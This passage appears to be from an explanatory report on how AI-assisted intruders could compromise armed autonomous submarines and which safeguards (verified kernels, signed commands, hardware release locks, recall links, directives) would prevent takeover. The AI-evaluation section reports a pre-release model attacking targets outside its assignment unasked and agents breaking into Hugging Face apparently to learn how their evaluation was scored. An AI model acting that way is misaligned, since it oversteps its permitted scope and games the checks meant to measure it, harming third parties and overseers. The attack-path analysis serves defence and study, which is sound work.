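No public evidence has settled the dispute. The drone's condition fits a controlled landing, but it might also have survived if it lost its link and glided down. Even in Iran's account, the attackers used jamming and deception and did not enter the drone's computers. The case is stronger evidence of what can happen after a capture, since Iran later displayed drones of its own that closely resembled the Sentinel.

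### How AI changes the cost of breaking in

An intruder needs skill to find faults in programs, get from one computer to the next and adapt when an attempt fails. AI models can now do part of this work, which makes attacks cheaper and lets an attacker try more targets at once.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how much of a cyberattack AI models can complete on a simulated corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. With equal computing budgets, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

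A simulated corporate network is not a weapon system. AISI's simulation had no defenders working against the intruder, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. With a 30 per cent chance of success each time, ten independent attempts would give

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

chance of at least one success. If the first failed attempt alerted the defenders and they shut the intruder out, the chance would stay at 30 per cent. An XLUUV is also out of reach for most of a patrol, and its specialised software is not available for an outsider to practise on.

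A second AISI simulation is somewhat closer to an attack on a vehicle, because its target is an industrial control system, in which computers operate machinery. Models released up to February 2026 completed at most 1.4 of its seven steps on average. Models have improved quickly since then, so this result is a poor guide to what the latest ones can do.

The corporate result is more relevant to the organisations that supply and support the submarine. A software supplier's office network is a corporate network, and parts of a shore control centre may resemble one. AI could therefore make it easier to reach the suppliers and equipment that later connect to the vehicle, even if the vehicle remains difficult to attack.

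In September 2026 The Next Web reported on AISI's tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

At least one serious case has also occurred outside a simulation. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company from which many developers download AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. That finding does not suggest that they tried to plant a backdoor, but a developer who reuses a downloaded model depends on the security of companies like Hugging Face.

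Defenders can use the same AI models to search their own software for faults, and they have an advantage if only they have the source code. For a vehicle like Orca, the contractor has the source code, but the navy that operates the vehicle may not. Capturing a vehicle would reduce the defenders' advantage, because an adversary could copy its software and have AI models search it for weaknesses without risking detection.

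## Whether an intruder could take control, and what would prevent it

An intruder who gets into a submarine's software or supporting computers does not automatically gain control of the vehicle. The table lists five possible results of an intrusion, roughly in order of the harm they could do.

| Result | What the intruder must be able to do | Is it takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | Copy plans, recordings or keys | No |
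| Disabled vehicle | Damage one part that the vehicle cannot sail without | No |
| Diverted vehicle | Change its course or its mission plan | Yes |
| Corrupted target list | Change the stored data on which ships it may attack | Only if this directs the weapon at a ship the intruder chose |
| Weapon fired at the intruder's choice | Choose the target and the moment, and satisfy every check on release | Yes |

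The most harmful results are not always the hardest to achieve. An intruder needs some control over the vehicle at sea to fire the weapon at will, but may be able to corrupt the target list by changing one file before departure. The vehicle would then carry out the attack by its normal procedure.

Deleting a hospital ship from the list of protected ships would not count as takeover, because the intruder could not make the vehicle encounter that ship or attack it. Getting the vehicle to classify one particular ferry as an enemy frigate would count, because the intruder would have chosen the victim, though not the time of the attack.

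### The takeover argument

The claim that an intruder could turn the submarine's weapon on a target of their choice depends on five premises:

1. The intruder gets into some part of the system.
2. That access reaches the functions that steer the vehicle or release the weapon.
3. The intruder's commands pass the vehicle's checks.
4. The vehicle can carry them out.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

If each of the five premises had a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) of being true once the earlier ones were, all five would be true in about 0.24 per cent of attempts, or one in 400. The chance is higher for an intruder who starts by altering the control software before its supplier signs it, because that intruder has already reached the steering and passed the checks. With those two premises certain, the chance rises to 2.7 per cent, or about one in 37.

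### Getting in and reaching the controls

A navy should probably assume that someone will break into an autonomous submarine's systems. Official testers have often broken into weapons under development. The best argument against this assumption is that a submerged vehicle is out of reach for most of its patrol, but most routes of entry are through suppliers, maintenance equipment or the shore control centre.

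One way to make entry harder is for two teams to separately turn the same source code into a finished program and compare the results bit by bit. This would expose a change that an intruder made during that step, as one did at SolarWinds, but not a change to the source code itself.

The second premise is easier to dispute, because designers can put the camera, the classifier and the weapon controls on separate computers. An intruder who controlled the camera would still have to break into another machine to reach the rudder. The computers must stay connected, since the weapon controls need the target's location, but designers can restrict the connection to short messages in a fixed format, such as a bearing, a range and a type.

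Even with this separation, an intruder who controls the classifier can send a false contact in the correct format, and the weapon computer will accept it. This does not give the intruder control of the weapon computer, and other sensors or a human may detect the false contact.

Engineers can also separate programs that run on a single computer. The kernel, the core of an operating system, determines which parts of the memory each program may use. If the kernel has no faults, an intruder who controls one program cannot alter the others.

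Testing alone cannot establish that a kernel has no faults. Even a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code. Ordinary operating systems have millions of lines, far too many to verify this way.

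### DARPA's HACMS experiments

DARPA tested this approach on real vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. Its teams rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team of professional hackers had easily defeated the original software, and then tried to break into the rebuilt version.

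| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, after the first phase | The source code and six weeks | They found no way to take control |
| Little Bird, 2015 | Control of the part of the computer that ran the camera, and six weeks | They failed to reach the flight controls |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software, and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance | They compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight |

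Klein, Andronick and colleagues, who worked on the kernel, described the 2017 flight in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). That flight is the most relevant of the three tests to a submarine, because the infected USB stick imitated how malicious software could get aboard in port.

The results are good evidence against the second premise, since the attackers started inside the vehicle and still could not reach its controls. They also show that engineers can rebuild an existing vehicle in this way. However, the attackers had only six weeks, while a state could spend years, and much of the public account comes from people who took part in the programme.

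The published accounts don't describe any tests of a weapon or sonar classifier, or any attacks involving altered chips, stolen signing keys, or an insider who could change the specification. An insider could be especially dangerous because a proof shows only that the software meets its specification. If the specification lets a payload request a launch without further checks, verified software will pass the request on.

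Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program work out data belonging to another. The proofs for seL4 had not covered leaks of this kind. The flaws did not give attackers direct control, but the leaked data could include a cryptographic key.

Formal verification is also much less useful for a classifier than for a kernel. It requires an exact specification, such as which memory a program may use, and nobody can write one that defines which sounds come from a frigate.

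### Commands that the vehicle would accept

An intruder who can send messages but has no valid key should fail at the third premise. But an adversary who captures the vehicle can copy the secret key used for the authentication codes described earlier. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the control centre signs each command with a private key, and the vehicle checks it with a public key that cannot be used to sign commands. Capturing the vehicle would therefore not let anyone forge commands to the rest of the fleet.

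Signatures take longer to send over a slow link. A common type is 512 bits long and would take 6.4 seconds at 80 bits per second, compared with 0.4 seconds for a 32-bit authentication code. A navy could use short codes for routine messages and signatures for commands that release a weapon or change the target list.

An intruder inside the control centre may not need to steal the signing key. They could alter an order before an officer signs it, and the vehicle would receive a false order with a genuine signature. Requiring two officers at different sites to sign would help, provided they checked the order on separate systems, because the second signature would add little if both officers relied on the same altered display.

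Signatures do not protect against malicious software that is already past the point where the vehicle checks them, because such software needs no outside command. To stop it from releasing a weapon, designers could make the release circuit require a code that is not stored on the vehicle. The control centre would send the code only after approving an attack, so an intruder who controlled every computer on board would still not have it. The circuit would have to check the code itself, in hardware that the other computers could not alter.

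### Limits of area and time

A vehicle can only carry out an intruder's commands within its physical limits. At 3 knots it covers about 133 kilometres a day, so diverting it to a shipping lane 500 kilometres away would take almost four days. It would also need enough battery power for the trip, and it could no longer threaten targets once it had fired its few torpedoes.

Designers can add a separate device that keeps the weapon locked outside a permitted area and after a set time. The area limit depends on the vehicle's estimate of its position, which an adversary can falsify with fake satellite signals. The time limit needs only a clock, so it can work without outside information.

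If the timer allowed attacks during only 12 hours of a 30-day patrol, the weapon would be locked more than 98 per cent of the time, but malicious software could wait for those 12 hours. These limits restrict where and when an intruder could attack, but they do not prevent an attack inside the permitted area and time.

That is also why they help less against a corrupted target list, though they can still reduce the number of ships at risk. The North Sea count mentioned earlier averaged 1,321 ships, so one hundredth of that sea would contain about 13 if the ships were evenly spread.

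Navies have long accepted limits of this kind. A 1907 Hague convention requires torpedoes to become harmless after missing their target, and drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

### Stopping the vehicle in time

Suppose the vehicle raises an antenna every 12 hours and malicious software fires the torpedo just after one of these contacts. The torpedo could reach its target within minutes, but the supervisor might not hear from the vehicle for almost 12 hours. A person could stop such an attack only if they had noticed something wrong at an earlier contact.

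The vehicle therefore needs a safe way to behave when it has no link. One option is to make permission to attack expire, so that the weapon stays unlocked only while the vehicle holds a recent signed message allowing attacks. Malicious software that blocked the link to hide from the vehicle's owners would then also lose the use of the weapon, unless it could alter the lock.

The navy has to choose how long each permission lasts. If permission lasts 24 hours, two failed contacts in a row would lock the weapon. If 5 per cent of scheduled contacts fail by chance, this would happen at least once on about 13 per cent of 30-day patrols. Extending permission to 36 hours would reduce that to 0.7 per cent, but would give an intruder another 12 hours.

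Other choices involve similar compromises, because an adversary who knows the rule can exploit it.

| What the vehicle does without a link | Benefit | How an adversary could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the mission and may attack | Jamming does not stop it | Nobody can stop a compromised vehicle |
| Continues but holds fire | It can still gather intelligence | Jamming disarms it |
| Returns to port | The navy can inspect it | Jamming ends the patrol, and the adversary may predict its route |
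| Surfaces and calls for help | A supervisor gets a fast link | The vehicle reveals itself and may be easier to capture |

Holding fire is the safest choice for civilians, but it may be unattractive to a navy at war. An adversary could jam the radio signals over a wide area and stop a submarine from firing without having to find it.

The takeover argument is strongest at its first and last premises. Good separation, signed commands and an independent lock could make the three premises in between false, but no navy is known to have published evidence that an armed XLUUV has all of these safeguards. An intruder who corrupts the target list avoids much of the difficulty, because they need to pass only the checks on the list. The vehicle's own software then issues the attack commands, and the launch looks normal.

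### Recall or isolation

A navy might try to prevent hacking at sea by having the submarine accept no messages until it returns, but then it could not recall the submarine during the mission.

Being able to recall the submarine at any time is hard. To receive very low frequency radio, it would have to stay near the surface, where it is easier to find, or float an antenna there.

| Event | Submarine that can be recalled | Submarine that accepts no message |
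|---|---|---|
| A ceasefire begins | It can stop within minutes | It may attack until its patrol or its timer ends |
| The navy finds a fault in the classifier | It can receive an order to hold fire | It continues with the fault |
| An adversary sends a false command | It depends on its signature checks | It ignores the command |
| An intruder takes over the control centre | The intruder may be able to give it orders | It is safe if it has already left |
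| Someone installed malicious software in port | The navy may be able to stop it, if the software has not disabled the receiver | Nobody can stop it |
| An adversary jams the link | It needs a rule for losing the link | Nothing changes |

Isolating the submarine during a patrol prevents attacks through its communications link. It does not stop attacks that began before departure, which include most of the serious ones, such as altered updates and poisoned models, and it leaves the navy unable to intervene when one appears.

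Isolating the submarine greatly reduces human control. If a ceasefire begins at a random moment in a 30-day patrol, it would continue for another 15 days on average without knowing about the ceasefire. A submarine that checked for messages every 12 hours would learn of the ceasefire after an average of six hours. A shorter patrol, or a timer that locked the weapon after a few days, would narrow the difference.

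As a compromise, the submarine could accept only commands that reduce the use of force, such as "hold fire" or "return". No message could then add a target or unlock the weapon. Someone who forged such a command could stop the submarine from attacking, which would matter militarily, but could not use the link to make it attack a ferry.

The command could also be very short. Before departure, the navy would choose a secret 128-bit number for each vehicle and store only a scrambled version on board. The scrambling function would be practically impossible to reverse, so a captor who read the vehicle's memory would not learn the number. To stop the vehicle, the navy would transmit the number, which would take 1.6 seconds at 80 bits per second. The vehicle would scramble the number it received and stop if the result matched the stored version.

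With this design, a navy cannot approve individual attacks from shore or correct the target list while the submarine is at sea. To approve each attack, it would need a link that can authorize one, and it would have to protect that link against intruders.

### Human authorisation and a false picture

A person can authorise an attack by approving each launch, by selecting a particular ship or group of ships in advance, or by defining a type of target and an area before the vehicle leaves. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Approving each launch gives the person the most control, but even that fails if the information they receive is false.

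Suppose an intruder has altered the classifier so that it labels a merchant ship as a frigate. The supervisor receives a position, the word "frigate" and a score of 0.97, so they have no reason to refuse, although they have the authority to. Because their approval is genuine, the release circuit unlocks as designed.

The same thing can happen without an intruder. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The operators could have stopped the launch, but they accepted the classification.

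Authorisation gives real protection when the supervisor has evidence that did not pass through the same software, such as satellite images, a recent list of ships with safe conduct, or reports from an aircraft. In the example, a satellite image of a cargo ship at the reported position would give the supervisor a reason to refuse. A raw recording or picture from the vehicle would be better than a label, but an intruder who controlled the vehicle's computers could falsify those too.

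Time pressure also weakens the check, because a supervisor with a minute to decide is more likely to accept the software's answer than one who receives a single request a week and can investigate it. An XLUUV moves slowly, and the ships it follows may stay in range for an hour or more, so a navy could often give supervisors more time than an air-defence crew gets.

### What the American directive requires

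The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public text is dated 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department wrongly believed the original version prohibited such weapons.

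Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank or aircraft does not. By the same logic, an order to attack any frigate of one class would make an XLUUV an autonomous weapon. The table applies the definitions to several possible orders.

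| Order to the vehicle | Likely treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Attack this ship, which an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous, no special senior review |
| Attack this flotilla, which an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous, no special senior review |
| Attack any frigate of this class inside this area | Autonomous, senior review required |
| The same, with a supervisor who can stop the attack | Autonomous, senior review still required |
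| Defend the vehicle against attacking equipment, under supervision | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| Lay mines | The directive does not apply to mines |

Where the directive requires a senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new approvals.

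The text includes several of the safeguards discussed above. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. Its design must include cybersecurity, protection against tampering, and clear procedures for operators to switch functions off. The definition of failure includes cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, spoofing and decoys. The text also states that reducing failures does not mean minimizing risk by never attacking.

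One of the department's ethical principles, repeated in the directive, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A submarine that accepts no messages would be hard to reconcile with that principle. An onboard timer or fault detector might satisfy the wording, but no person could intervene.

The 2012 version said that after losing communications, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no separate clause about this, but its definitions lead to a similar result, because a vehicle designed to choose its own targets after losing the link would count as autonomous and would normally need the senior review.

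The directive applies to weapon systems, and it is unclear how far that covers the software ashore that compiles the target list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's rules on testing and security would then apply to more of the places where an intruder could corrupt the list.

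This text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. As of March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the latest update as January 2023. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, citing The Washington Post, reported in late September that the revision was still under way, and no replacement is publicly known.

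The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine describes an expected move towards systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These accounts could both be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice.

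Rules do not ensure that projects follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But monitoring matters for an armed XLUUV, because a vehicle that passed its tests can become unsafe when the ships around it change.

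### The UN review conference

There is still no international treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. The most recent attempt to start negotiating one was at the Geneva Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

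Countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop "an instrument" and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The instrument could still become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

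Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, gives a more critical account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, but his description of the outcome matches the other reports. He writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the final text says "elaborate", and that a reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared in the last hours. The group must also work by consensus, which lets any country block a binding text.

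An earlier change bears more directly on human authorisation. In September, American and Russian delegates secured the removal of a draft requirement for a person to verify targets identified by AI, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also relays reporting by The Washington Post. The draft would not have bound anyone by itself, and existing law, including the duty to check before attacking, still applies.

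### One flaw in every vehicle

If a navy buys 20 submarines with the same software, all 20 may have the same flaw. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, made this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Different crews will often make different mistakes, but copies of a program give the same answer to the same input, so one fault can cause many wrong attacks before anyone intervenes. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) raised similar concerns that year in a paper on accidents with autonomous weapons.

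Suppose each of 20 submarines faces a confusing situation once. If they have crews, each crew has an independent 5 per cent chance of attacking the wrong ship. If they are uncrewed, there is a 5 per cent chance that they share a flaw that makes all of them attack the wrong ship.

| | 20 independent crews | 20 identical vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong attack | 36% | 95% |
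| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 90 million | 5% |

The average is the same, and the identical vehicles are more likely to make no mistakes. Scharre's argument therefore depends on many mistakes made together being worse than the same number made separately. That seems plausible for armed submarines. One wrong sinking might lead to an apology and an inquiry, while 20 in a month could draw neutral countries into a war.

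An adversary makes the problem worse because they can look for the flaw, for instance in a captured vehicle, and choose when to use it against the other 19. A backdoor in a shared classifier would also be in every copy.

Crewed fleets share flaws too. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mk 14 torpedo, which ran about 10 feet (3 metres) deeper than its setting and had faulty detonators. The navy took until late 1943 to correct all the faults. Crews also share training and doctrine, so their mistakes are less independent than the table assumes. But those torpedoes mostly failed to sink enemy ships, and the crews noticed and complained. If an uncrewed vehicle sinks the wrong ship, it may record the attack as a success, and the flaw could go unnoticed.

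Software is also easier to correct than people, since one update can fix every copy. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon, the 2023 directive requires evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But submerged vehicles may not get the update until they return to port.

A navy could instead install different software in different vehicles. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They gave 27 programmers the same task and ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, partly because the programmers made similar mistakes. Classifiers trained on the same recordings would probably share errors too. Different software should still help against an intruder, who would have to find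 a separate way into each version, but the navy would have more programs to maintain and secure.

Limits on each vehicle also limit the whole fleet. Twenty vehicles with one torpedo each can make at most 20 wrong attacks. A navy could also send two on patrol before trusting the rest with the same software. A way to stop the other vehicles after the first mistake would help even more. Suppose all 20 share a flaw that would make each one carry out a wrong attack at a random moment during the same 30-day patrol. If the vehicles accept no messages, all 20 attacks would happen. If the navy learns of the first attack within a day and can reach every vehicle within another 12 hours, about one more attack would happen on average before the fleet stops.
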